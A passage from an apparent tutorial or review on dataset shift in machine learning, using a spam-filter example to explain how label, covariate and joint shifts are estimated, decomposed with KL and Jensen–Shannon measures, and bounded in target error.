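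To adapt a model, one retrains it on the source data, multiplying each example's loss by its weight. The weighting matters only if the model can't represent P(Y|X) well. Suppose a model must give every email the same label. "Always spam" and "never spam" are each 50% accurate on the source data, but after weighting, "always spam" is 60.8% accurate, making it the better choice. A model that can treat emails with and without links separately gains nothing, because weighting doesn't change which label is more likely in each group.

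Weighting also makes the result less stable, because a few source examples with very large weights can dominate the training. Lipton and colleagues note that it may be better to accept the bias of an unweighted model than the variance of a weighted one.

### The posterior formula and expectation-maximisation for label shift

The previous section gave a formula for P(Y|X) after a factorizable shift. For label shift, where v(y) is Q(y)/P(y), the formula multiplies each label's old posterior probability by v(y) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

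If the share of spam has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, we can correct the source model without retraining it by multiplying its probability for spam by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and its probability for ordinary mail by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For an email without a link, this gives 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 for spam and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for ordinary mail, so the two labels are equally likely.

The formula requires Q(y), which is usually unknown. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) estimate it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the label shares:

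1. Start with the source's label shares.
2. Use the posterior formula to calculate each target example's label probabilities.
3. Average these probabilities over the target examples to get new label shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

In the example with 68% links, the estimated share of spam starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.608, 0.675, 0.716 and 0.743, approaching 0.8. The first update gives exactly the covariate-shift estimate because it uses the old P(Y|X). Tasche proved in 2026 that, under mild conditions, no update worsens the fit to the observed feature distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are.

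EM can improve the fit and still leave it poor. If 90% of the target emails contain a link, the estimate approaches 100% spam, but under label shift even a set made up entirely of spam would have links in only 80% of its emails. Someone who looked only at the estimated spam share would miss this contradiction. EM also depends on the source model's probabilities being accurate, since it uses them in every step.

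### The confusion-matrix method

Lipton and colleagues' method needs only a classifier's predictions. In their example, a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and some months later the classifier flags 5% of patients. They ask what the real rate is now.

Their answer rests on the fact that, under label shift, patients with pneumonia produce the same X-rays as before, so the classifier flags the same share of them. The same goes for patients without it. Let ŷ be the prediction and w(y) the ratio Q(y)/P(y). Then

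Q(ŷ) = sum over all y of P(ŷ,y) w(y)

The numbers P(ŷ,y) form the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often each prediction occurs together with each true label. One estimates it on held-out source data, counts the predictions on the target, and solves for w. With the predictor "Y equals X", the equations for the spam example are

0.4 w(0) + 0.1 w(1) = 0.32
0.1 w(0) + 0.4 w(1) = 0.68

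The solution is w(0) = 0.4 and w(1) = 1.6, which again means 80% spam. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier with these ratios as weights. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. Predicting the opposite of X is right only 20% of the time on the source but leads to the same answer. A constant predictor fails because its output carries no information about the label. In between, a weak classifier makes the estimate noisy. For two labels, the calculation divides the sampling error in the share of positive predictions by the difference between the classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. With 1,000 target emails and rates of 80% and 20%, the standard error of the estimated spam share is about 2.5 percentage points. With rates of 55% and 45%, it is about 16 points. (Both figures ignore errors in the confusion matrix.)

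Unlike EM, the equations can give an impossible answer. At 90% links, the weight for ordinary mail is −0.33. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining because they can also arise by chance for rare classes. Anyone who does this should first check whether chance is a plausible explanation.

In tests on MNIST, Lipton and colleagues created label shift by removing some images of the digit 5 from the training and validation data. When they removed half of them, comparing the classifier's predictions detected the shift more reliably than comparing the images directly with a standard statistical test. Because they produced all their shifts by resampling labels, the experiments show how well the method works when label shift holds, but not how often label shift holds.

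### When label shares can be recovered

Even if label shift holds, the features must distinguish the classes for unlabeled target data to reveal the label shares. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) proves that the distribution of target features determines these shares if the class-conditional distributions P(X|Y) are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. Without this condition, more than one set of label shares can sometimes fit the same target features.

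With two labels, the condition only requires that the two distributions differ, but with three it can fail in less obvious ways, as it did for the newsletters in the previous section. A single binary feature cannot determine the shares of three classes, because it provides only one number and specifying the shares takes two.

The problem is worse in regression, where the label can take infinitely many values. Tasche's 2026 paper gives an example with a numerical label and a feature that takes the value 1 in 40% of target cases. Tasche ran a generalised EM method from three starting points. Each run reproduced the 40% almost exactly, but the estimated label distributions were clearly different. A good fit to the features does not show that the source distribution, the obvious starting point, is the right one.

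### Factorizable joint shift needs a further constraint

Factorizable joint shift, in which the density ratio is a function of x times a function of y, covers both covariate shift and label shift, but assuming it does not avoid the choice between them. In *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, Tasche proves that with two labels, if no feature value makes the label certain, a label's share of the target data can be anything between 0 and 1 under this assumption, whatever the target feature distribution.

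For the 68% example, a factorizable shift can produce 60.8%, 80% or 50% spam. In the 50% case, 68% of emails with a link and 12% of the others are spam, and the accuracy of "Y equals X" falls to 74%.

He et al. also proposed joint importance aligning to estimate such shifts without target labels. They reported that it tended to return covariate shift, which Tasche explains by noting that the method's objective implicitly assumes an unchanged P(Y|X). To prevent this, He et al. grouped the data into discrete cells, but Tasche finds no explanation of why that should work and advises caution.

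Tasche's 2026 paper makes the problem more manageable by treating the factorizable shift as a label shift followed by a covariate shift, with the constraint that the covariate shift must leave the label shares unchanged. Then v(y) must equal Q(y)/P(y), so the average of u(x) within each source class must be 1. Tasche's general algorithm, which extends the EM method to any kind of label, looks for the label shift that best matches the target features and uses a covariate shift to remove the remaining mismatch.

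With one binary feature, the constraint leaves only pure label shift. With three feature values, it can also allow a covariate shift. In the example, spam makes up 20% of emails with no link, 50% of those with one and 80% of those with several, and these groups are 25%, 50% and 25% of the source. Suppose their target shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. Label shift alone cannot produce these shares, because it always keeps the one-link group at 50%. The algorithm's label shift raises the share of spam to 78% and gives group shares of 17%, 50% and 33%. A covariate shift then multiplies these by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2, which reproduces the target exactly.

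Pure covariate shift also reproduces it exactly, with only 56% spam. The constraint therefore selects an answer, but we can't confirm from the features that it is right. Tasche also points out that the final covariate shift doesn't affect P(Y|X), so someone who only wants to predict labels can leave it out. It matters for finding out how the features are distributed within each class.

### When sparse joint shift can be recovered

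Sparse joint shift lets the label and a few features change together, while the other features keep their distribution given both. Assuming this kind of shift can make otherwise undetectable changes detectable. In the swapped table, capitals are the stable feature. Among emails without a link, the share of spam rises from 20% to 80%, so the share with capitals rises from 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% to 50%. Someone who knows that capitals are stable can calculate the new spam share from the 50% and detect the swap, even though the overall shares of links and capitals haven't changed. The calculation is the label-shift method applied separately to emails with and without a link.

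If nobody knows which feature is stable, two features are not enough to identify the shift without new labels. The same target frequencies also fit a shift in which links keep their relation to spam but capitals change theirs, so that spam makes up 14% of emails with capitals and 69% of the rest. The rule "Y equals X" would then be 80% accurate, compared with 20% under the swap.

Chen and colleagues prove that such ambiguity disappears if a condition holds for the set of features that truly shifted, paired with every other set, up to the permitted size, that might have shifted instead. For each pair, the features outside both sets must have linearly independent distributions across the labels, whatever values the features inside take. Only one target joint distribution then satisfies the assumption and matches the target feature distribution. In the example, links and capitals are the only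 features, so none remains outside both sets. A third, stable feature that differs between spam and ordinary mail could resolve the ambiguity.

The SEES method searches for weights that make the source features match the target's, where the weights depend only on the label and a few features. In an experiment on COVID-19 data, the rate of positive tests was raised from 40% to 80% for older people and to 50% for younger people. SEES correctly identified age as the shifted feature and estimated an accuracy gap of 16.7 percentage points, close to the true gap of 15.5. The confusion-matrix method estimated 26.3, and KLIEP, a method for covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

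That test was built to satisfy the assumption. Chen and colleagues also used three datasets with natural differences, between states for employment and income and between years for insurance. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of each method's estimate of the accuracy gap for one kind of model:

| Dataset | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Confusion matrix | KLIEP |
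|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment** | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| **Income** | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| **Insurance** | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

This is better evidence that the assumption is useful, though the advantage over the confusion-matrix method is small for insurance. Errors also tend to grow as more features shift. Tasche considers the choice of features an open problem without theory to guide it, and has doubts about the brute-force searches that Chen and colleagues use.

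### How many target labels are enough

A few labels can be enough to decide between two specific explanations. In the 68% example, 20% of emails without a link would be spam under covariate shift, and 50% under label shift. Suppose the operator labels 30 randomly chosen emails without a link and chooses label shift if at least 11 are spam. The chance of a wrong decision is about 3% under covariate shift and about 5% under label shift. Labelling emails with a link would be less efficient because the predicted spam rates, 80% and 94%, are closer together.

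Testing covariate shift against every alternative takes more labels, since P(Y|X) could have changed anywhere. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) explains that an ordinary test for a difference between the two joint distributions is unsuitable because it may reject when only P(X) has changed. The paper develops a test for differences in P(Y|X) that allows P(X) to differ but needs labels from both source and target. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) instead tests assumptions about the density ratio, including the covariate-shift assumption that it depends on x alone.

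Other tests reduce each labelled example to a single score, such as the size of the prediction error. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) weights the source scores by the density ratio and compares them with scores from a small labelled target sample. A difference means that P(Y|X) has changed or that the weights are wrong. Finding no difference doesn't establish that P(Y|X) is unchanged or that the weights are right, because some changes in P(Y|X) leave the scores unaffected. In the 68% example, the rule "Y equals X" has a 20% error rate under both covariate shift and label shift, so a test based on its errors could not separate them, however many labels it used.

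*WATCH* (2025) applies similar weighting to monitor a model as new cases arrive. Its alarms have the same two possible causes, a change in P(Y|X) or inaccurate weights.

Tests of label shift need equally careful reading. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) uses the known survival times of target patients to test whether P(X|Y) is the same in the source and target populations. The paper takes the p-value of 0.104 as support for label shift, but the test may have found no clear violation only because it had little power.

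When target labels arrive slowly, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives a way to check a correction that has already been proposed, for example by an expert. The method can confirm that the correction is consistent with the labels so far, but it doesn't estimate the size of the shift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines a few labels with unlabelled examples to detect a change in P(Y). In one simulation, where a label's share rose from 50% to 52%, the most powerful baseline was a test that used only the features, provided there were many unlabelled examples and X and Y were strongly correlated. This test was powerful because it assumed label shift, under which P(X) can change only if P(Y) changes.

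## Measuring the size of each part

When both datasets have labels, we can measure how large each part of a shift is, not only whether it occurred. Total variation distance is a poor tool for this because the distances for the parts don't sum to the distance between the joint distributions. For the covariate shift that raises P(X=1) from 0.5 to 0.8, the joint distributions are 0.3 apart. The label marginals are 0.18 apart, and the distributions of X given Y are 0.192 apart on average over the target's labels, for a total of 0.372.

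### The chain rule for Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence doesn't have this problem. It is the average, over target examples, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = sum over all x and y of Q(x,y) log (Q(x,y)/P(x,y))

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two tables are the same. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. By the product rule, the density ratio is a marginal ratio times a conditional ratio, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

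log (Q(x,y)/P(x,y)) = log (Q(x)/P(x)) + log (Q(y|x)/P(y|x))

Averaging both sides over the target gives the chain rule:

KL(Q(X,Y)‖P(X,Y)) = KL(Q(X)‖P(X)) + sum over all x of Q(x) KL(Q(Y|x)‖P(Y|x))

The total is therefore a marginal term plus an averaged conditional term. The same derivation works with X and Y exchanged.

In the covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so the conditional term is zero and the total equals the marginal term:

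0.2 ln (0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln (0.8/0.5) = 0.193 nats

In the other factorisation, the share of spam rises from 0.5 to 0.68, which contributes 0.32 ln (0.32/0.5) + 0.68 ln (0.68/0.5) = 0.066 nats. The share of emails with a link rises from 0.2 to 0.5 among ordinary mail (0.223 nats) and from 0.80 to 0.94 among spam (0.081 nats). Weighted by the target's label shares, these average 0.32 × 0.223 + 0.68 × 0.081 = 0.126 nats. The two terms again add up to 0.193 nats, apart from rounding.

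The same calculation for all the targets used so far gives:

| Target | Total | P(X) | Y given X | P(Y) | X given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| Label shift | 0.193 | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.193 | 0 |
| More links, same share of spam | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.246 |
| More bulk mailings | 0.145 | 0.120 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.040 |
| Swapped association | 0.832 | 0 | 0.832 | 0 | 0.832 |

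The choice of factorisation changes how the total shift divides into marginal and conditional parts, but not the total itself. Two thirds of the covariate shift is conditional under P(Y) P(X|Y), and two thirds of the label shift is conditional under P(X) P(Y|X). Calling a shift "two thirds conditional" therefore means little without specifying the factorisation.

On average, each email drawn from the target raises the log odds in favour of the target table over the other table by the total KL divergence. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 24 emails for the covariate shift and about 6 for the swapped table.

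Exchanging source and target also changes the total for the covariate shift, from 0.193 to 0.223 nats. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) averages over the target because this gives most weight to the regions where target data lie.

### Estimating the parts with classifiers

Polo and colleagues use the chain rule to estimate conditional terms that are hard to estimate directly. As in importance weighting, they estimate the density ratio with a classifier that tells source and target examples apart. They estimate the divergence by averaging the logarithm of this ratio over held-out target examples. A classifier given both x and y yields the total, one given only x yields the marginal term, and the difference is the conditional term. Because both estimates are noisy, the difference can be negative when the true value is close to zero.

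They then test whether each term is larger than chance would produce. For the marginals, they shuffle the record of which dataset each example came from. For P(X|Y), they shuffle it only among examples with the same label. For P(Y|X), they replace the target labels with random draws from a fitted model of P(Y|X), so the reliability of the false alarm rate depends on how accurate that model is.

One experiment used pure label shifts built from two image collections and a set of product reviews. Unless the shift was very small, the tests correctly flagged every distribution except P(X|Y). In another experiment, the source was MNIST and the target contained a growing share of USPS, a different set of handwritten digits. The tests flagged P(X) and P(X|Y) but not P(Y) or P(Y|X), and reweighting the training data for covariate shift improved a simple classifier. The improvement supports a diagnosis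 of covariate shift, although each dataset contributed only about 310 test images, too few to rule out a small change in P(Y|X).

Polo and colleagues also compared monthly credit data from Brazil, where the features described how people used credit and the label was whether they would fall behind on a payment in the next three months. From February 2020, just before the pandemic's economic crisis, changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up a larger share of the total shift than before. They speculate that banks' relief measures, such as longer payment periods, changed the relation between the features and the label.

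### The conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy

The KL divergence is infinite as soon as the target contains one pair that is impossible under the source. A related measure stays finite because it compares both datasets with their mixture. Mix the source and target in equal numbers, and let Z record which of the two an example came from. The mutual information I(Z; X,Y) is the average amount that an example's features and label reveal about Z. It can't exceed ln 2, because Z has only two equally likely values. It too follows a chain rule:

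I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, call the two terms covariate shift and concept shift. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) extends the split to any number of datasets.

Federici and colleagues also prove that, with equal mixing, any model's errors on source and target sum to at least twice the conditional term. They measure error by the KL divergence between the true P(Y|X) and the model's probabilities. The conditional term is 0.193 nats for the swapped table, so the two errors sum to at least 0.385. A model that gives every email a 50% chance of being spam reaches this limit. A model that has learned the source perfectly has an error of zero on the source and 0.832 on the target.

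In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (August 2026), Oda proposed a simple way to estimate the conditional term, called the conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy. Two classifiers predict Z, one from x alone and the other from x and y. Each classifier's log loss is the average, over held-out data, of −log of the probability it gave to the right dataset. The discrepancy is the first classifier's loss minus the second's.

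In the covariate shift example, the probability that an email comes from the target is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 if it has no link and 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 if it has one. Knowing whether the email is spam changes neither probability, so both classifiers have a loss of 0.642 and the discrepancy is zero. In the swapped table, the link alone gives no information about which dataset an email comes from, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. Given both the link and the label, the probability that the email comes from the target is 0.2 or 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.500. The difference between the two losses is the 0.193 nats above.

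Oda proves that the discrepancy is zero under every covariate shift, however large. Conversely, a discrepancy of zero implies that P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets, but only at feature values that occur in both. Since the total can't exceed ln 2, the discrepancy can't exceed ln 2 minus the marginal term. When the features almost identify the dataset, the marginal term is close to ln 2, so the discrepancy is low even if P(Y|X) differs. Oda recommends deferring the decision in that case rather than concluding that P(Y|X) is the same.

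If P(X) is unchanged and the features fully determine the label, the discrepancy divided by ln 2 is the share of cases whose label has changed. For example, if 15% of people have a blood pressure between 130 and 139, lowering the threshold for hypertension from 140 to 130 gives a discrepancy of 0.15 × 0.693 = 0.104 nats. This rule doesn't hold when labels are noisy. In the swapped table, the likelier label changes for every email, but the discrepancy divided by ln 2 is 28%.

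The discrepancy measures how much P(Y|X) changes, whatever the causal direction. It can therefore be above zero when the mechanism hasn't changed, although Oda describes it as a test for a change of mechanism. In the running example, the label shift gives a discrepancy of 0.034 nats, even though links appear in spam and in ordinary mail at the same rates as before.

Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets with known shifts, some synthetic and some built from data on electricity prices and forest cover. The score was the AUC, here the chance that a measure ranks a pair with concept shift above a pair with only covariate shift:

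| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy | 1.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity | 1.0 |
| Classifier test with local shuffling | 0.90 |
| Scores that test a model from one dataset on the other, and similar | 0.78–0.82 |
| Distances between feature distributions | 0.0 |

Distances between feature distributions don't measure concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), because they ignore it and are large for covariate shift. Training a model on one dataset and testing it on the other is also unreliable, because the model has to extrapolate to inputs it never trained on, and its mistakes there look like concept shift. On one synthetic covariate shift, a score from this kind of test rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs moved apart, while the discrepancy stayed within 0.002 of zero.

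The nearest-neighbour estimate did equally well on these datasets, which have at most 54 features, but it failed with more. Oda added increasing numbers of irrelevant features to a task with two informative ones, using 6,000 examples from each dataset. The nearest-neighbour AUC was perfect up to 32 dimensions, fell to 0.72 at 64 and was no better than chance from 256 onwards. With random forests, the discrepancy's AUC stayed at 1.0 up to 128 dimensions, and with gradient boosting, a stronger kind of classifier, it was still 1.0 at 256. With more data, the classifiers worked in higher dimensions, but the nearest-neighbour method still failed.

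An imperfect classifier can bias the estimated discrepancy in either direction. If the loss of the classifier with only x exceeds the best possible loss by ε₁, and that of the classifier with x and y exceeds it by ε₂, the estimate is off by ε₁ − ε₂. A false alarm can therefore come only from error in the classifier with x alone. Oda built an example in which a linear classifier couldn't detect a change in the spread of the features from x alone, but the label revealed it. The estimate was 0.024 nats although P(Y|X) had not changed, and using gradient boosting removed the error.

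The method can also miss small real changes. It easily detected a swap of two forest types in a region with 22% of the data. Differences between groups of human annotators who labeled the same kind of images, such as fast and slow annotators, were too small for it to detect.

### Earlier bounds on target error

None of these measures quantifies how much a shift lowers accuracy. The covariate shift and the label shift each measure 0.193 nats and leave the accuracy of "Y equals X" at 80%. The shift to more links with the same share of spam measures 0.246 nats and lowers that accuracy to 68%. Research on domain adaptation, which adapts models from a source to a target, has instead looked for upper bounds on the target risk.

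The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and their earlier work. Leaving out sampling error, it is

target risk ≤ source risk + d + λ

Here d measures the marginal shift. Any two predictors in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs. It is unaffected by changes in P(X) that don't alter how often any pair disagrees, and computing it requires no labels. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target risk that a single predictor in the class can achieve. It reflects changes in P(Y|X) but also includes label noise, and computing it requires target labels.

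Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replaced λ with an explicit conditional term. Write f_P(x) and f_Q(x) for the probability that Y = 1 given x under source and target. Their bound is

target risk ≤ source risk + d′ + average of |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|

where d′ is a distance similar to d, and the average is over source or target inputs, whichever is smaller. Under covariate shift the last term disappears. The idea was not entirely new: Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, credits Ben-David and colleagues with a bound that already has such a term, next to the total variation distance between the feature distributions.

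### Support mismatch

The conditional term compares f_P and f_Q at the same x, which is impossible where one of them is undefined. If the source contains no emails with a link, P(Y=1|X=1) is 0/0, and we can give it any value without contradicting the source distribution.

An example that Zhao and colleagues use for another purpose shows the difficulty. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. Zhao and colleagues calculate a conditional term of 0.5, which assumes that the source rule, "1 above −0.5", also applies between 1 and 2. But the rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5" fits the source just as well and labels every target input correctly. With that rule, the conditional term is zero and the shift is a pure covariate shift.

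The same trick works for any two distributions with disjoint input supports. A single P(Y|X) can equal the source's conditional on source inputs and the target's conditional on target inputs, so the shift can be described as a change in P(X) alone. No amount of data could confirm or refute this description.

When the source and target supports partly overlap, the ambiguity is limited. Suppose the source has only emails with X = 0 or X = 1, while 10% of target emails have X = 2 and 60% of those are spam. The source's spam probability at X = 2 is undefined, and any value chosen for it would differ from 0.6 by between 0 and 0.6. The average difference over target emails is therefore uncertain by up to 0.06.

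In this situation, the KL divergence is infinite. If the supports are disjoint, the conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy is zero, because the features already identify the dataset. For someone who only wants to use a model on new data, a mismatch in support is worse than a difference in frequencies. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that overlapping support is enough for a model to transfer, even if the densities differ. This assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, so that a model can learn it from the source wherever the target has inputs.

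### Pairing nearby points

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, which Hongbo Chen and Li Charlie Xia presented at ICML 2026, proposes a conditional term that exists even when the supports are disjoint. A preliminary version, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), had already identified the same problem. The proposed term compares labels across pairs of nearby source and target points rather than at the same x.

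The pairs come from optimal transport, a method for turning the source distribution into the target by moving probability between points. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each source point to each target point, and the best plan minimizes the average distance moved. Chen and Xia use the entropic version, which minimizes the average distance plus a penalty, with weight β, on plans that tie particular source points closely to particular target points. The minimum of this sum is their marginal term, S_X. For each pair in the best plan, they then compute the smallest average change that turns the source point's label distribution into the target point's. Their conditional term, S_Y|X, is the average of these values over all pairs.

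For the covariate shift, if β is negligible and the distance between "no link" and "link" is 1, the plan moves 0.3 of the probability from X = 0 to X = 1 and leaves the rest in place, so S_X = 0.3. Pairs with the same x have the same share of spam, so they add nothing to S_Y|X. The moved pairs match emails without a link (20% spam) to emails with one (80% spam), a difference of 0.6. Therefore S_Y|X = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, even though P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

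With this solution, S_Y|X mixes a change in P(Y|X) with the ordinary variation of P(Y|X) between different inputs, so a positive value is not evidence of concept shift. Unlike the terms in the chain rule, S_X and S_Y|X also do not add up to a fixed total. When P(X) stays the same, a positive S_Y|X can only come from a change in P(Y|X). For the swapped table, the method gives S_X = 0 and S_Y|X = 0.6.

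In the example of Zhao and colleagues, every source point lies to the left of every target point, so all transport plans have the same average distance, 2, and are equally good without the entropy penalty. One plan pairs only points with equal labels and gives S_Y|X = 0, while another pairs only points with different labels and gives 1. Any positive β selects the plan that spreads each source point evenly over the whole target, which gives S_Y|X = 0.5. This value is unique, but it comes from the penalty and gives no information about how the source would have labelled the target's inputs.

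### The transport bound

The main use of the two terms is an error bound:

target risk ≤ source risk + L_h L′ S_X + L S_Y|X

The constants express assumptions about smoothness. L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, so moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L_h × r. Similarly, L′ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction, and L limits how fast it can change with the label. For the absolute loss |y − h(x)|, L′ and L are both 1.

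The proof limits how much the loss can change across each pair. The change in prediction contributes at most L_h L′ times the distance between the inputs, and the change in label contributes at most L times the difference between the labels. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound. It holds for regression, for more than two classes and for noisy labels, whereas Zhao and colleagues' bound covers only binary classification with absolute loss.

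The assumptions exclude some models and make the bound weak for others. With continuous features, a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has no finite L_h. For cross-entropy, a common training loss, the model's probabilities must stay away from 0 and 1. If they lie between 0.01 and 0.99, L is 4.6 and L′ is 100, so even a small marginal term can make the bound too loose to be useful.

For the predictor "Y equals X", whose source risk is 0.2, the three bounds compare as follows:

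| | Actual target risk | Bound with λ | Bound with average of \|f_P − f_Q\| | Transport bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| **Swapped association** | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the swapped table, the bound with λ exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative, while the other two are exact. Under covariate shift, all three are far too high because they must also hold for a predictor whose errors are concentrated in the emails that became more common. The transport bound is higher than Zhao and colleagues' bound because it counts 0.18 as conditional. The bound from the total variation distance between the joint tables is as good as any of the three, at 0.5 and 0.8, but that distance is hard to estimate with many features.

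Chen and Xia report the opposite ranking in a synthetic task with ten features. As the inputs or the labelling rule shifted further, their bound became clearly lower than that of Zhao and colleagues. When the model is smooth, moving the inputs a short way adds little to the transport bound, even if it makes the two feature distributions easy to tell apart. But all inputs in this task were normally distributed, so source and target had the same support. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of smoothness but doesn't test how the bound handles disjoint supports.

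### Estimation with many features and noisy labels

Estimating both terms from samples introduces further error. With many features, two samples from the same distribution lie far apart because the space is so large, so the estimated marginal term is too high. For small β, this error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d the number of features, so halving it with ten features takes about a thousand times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for it by splitting each sample in half and using the distance between halves of the same sample to estimate the sampling error in the measured distance. In a simulation with 70 features, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance.

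The conditional term has a bias that more data can't remove. Each example has only one label, so the estimator compares single labels instead of label distributions, and two labels can differ by chance even when their distributions are the same. Suppose the source and target are both the running table. For a given x, two independently drawn labels differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the estimate is about 0.32 when the true value is zero. For the swapped table, the estimate is about 0.68 when the true value is 0.6. Subtracting 0.32 from both estimates would not fix the bias, since the second would become 0.36, which is further from 0.6.

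Chen and Xia prove that the bias is zero when the features determine the label, and that it is otherwise at most the sum of the two datasets' noise levels, each measured as the square root of the lowest possible mean squared error. They also measured it in a simulation where the true conditional term was 1:

| Standard deviation of the label noise | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 |
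| 1 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 11.35 |

The estimate is usable when the noise is small compared with the shift. Beyond that, it mostly measures noise.

### Results on enzymes, digits and pictures

Chen and Xia tested the bound on three tasks. The first was to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their stability, using public competition data on 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on the 60 families with the lowest error in a preliminary run and treated each of the other 120 as a separate target. The estimated bound was mostly just above the actual error. The conditional term was large, and they concluded that differences in P(Y|X) between families explain why thousands of competitors found the task hard.

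The bound agrees with the error, which is good evidence that the bound can be informative in practice. The explanation is less certain, because measurement noise and the pairing of different mutations both raise the conditional term, and the average family has only 50 examples.

In ColoredMNIST, the model sorts 70,000 coloured digits into two classes, and the relation between colour and class changes between datasets. PACS has 9,991 pictures of objects in different styles. For both datasets, Chen and Xia measured the shift in the model's internal features rather than in the raw pixels, because L_h is much easier to determine for the final layer than for a whole network. They recalculated the bound repeatedly during training. On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the test error closely, and two training methods that reduce the marginal term had lower bounds and lower errors. On PACS, the bound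 was much higher than the error, though the two still moved together within each training run. The bound could therefore help compare versions of a model on PACS, but it could not guarantee a useful level of accuracy.

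## Attributing lost accuracy to each part

The size of a shift is a poor guide to its cost, because accuracy depends on the predictor as well as on the data. Suppose links become more common in emails, so that P(X=1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of spam among emails with a link falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Emails without a link are still spam 20% of the time. The target is then:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Q(X) |
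|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| **X = 1** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| **Q(Y)** | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |

The error of the predictor "Y equals X" rises from 0.20 to 0.44. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats, of which 0.19 comes from the change in P(X) and 0.18 from the change in P(Y|X). The two parts are about equal in size, but the increase in links alone, which is the covariate shift from the earlier sections, did not raise this predictor's error.

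The same shift helps a filter that never marks anything as spam. Its error falls from 50% to 44%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with GroupDRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. When they changed the relation between colour and class, the ordinary network lost accuracy, while the GroupDRO network lost almost none.

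### Order dependence and the interaction term

The conditional risk r(x) is the average loss among examples with the feature value x. For "Y equals X", it is 0.2 for both feature values under the source. Under the target, it is 0.2 without a link and 0.5 with one. Averaging either conditional risk over either distribution of X gives four overall error rates:

| | Source P(X) | Target P(X) |
|---|---|---|
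| **Source Y given X** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Target Y given X** | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The top left and bottom right cells are the real source and target. The other two are hypothetical mixtures that change one factor and keep the other. There are two ways to get from source to target through them, and they divide the total rise of 0.24 differently:

| Order | Attributed to P(X) | Attributed to Y given X |
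|---|---|---|
| **P(X) changes first** | 0 | 0.24 |
| **Y given X changes first** | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The difference of 0.09 is an interaction between the two changes. Emails with a link have become both more common and harder to classify, and this part of the extra error needs both changes. In general,

interaction = sum over all x of (Q(x) − P(x)) × (r_Q(x) − r_P(x))

which here is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The order makes no difference if the conditional risk changes by the same amount for every x.

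Neither order is correct in general. Restoring only the old relation between links and spam would reduce the error by 0.24, and restoring only the old mix of emails would reduce it by 0.09. These add up to 0.33, more than the total rise in error, because either repair removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

Both orders are special cases of one formula, in which s is some distribution of X:

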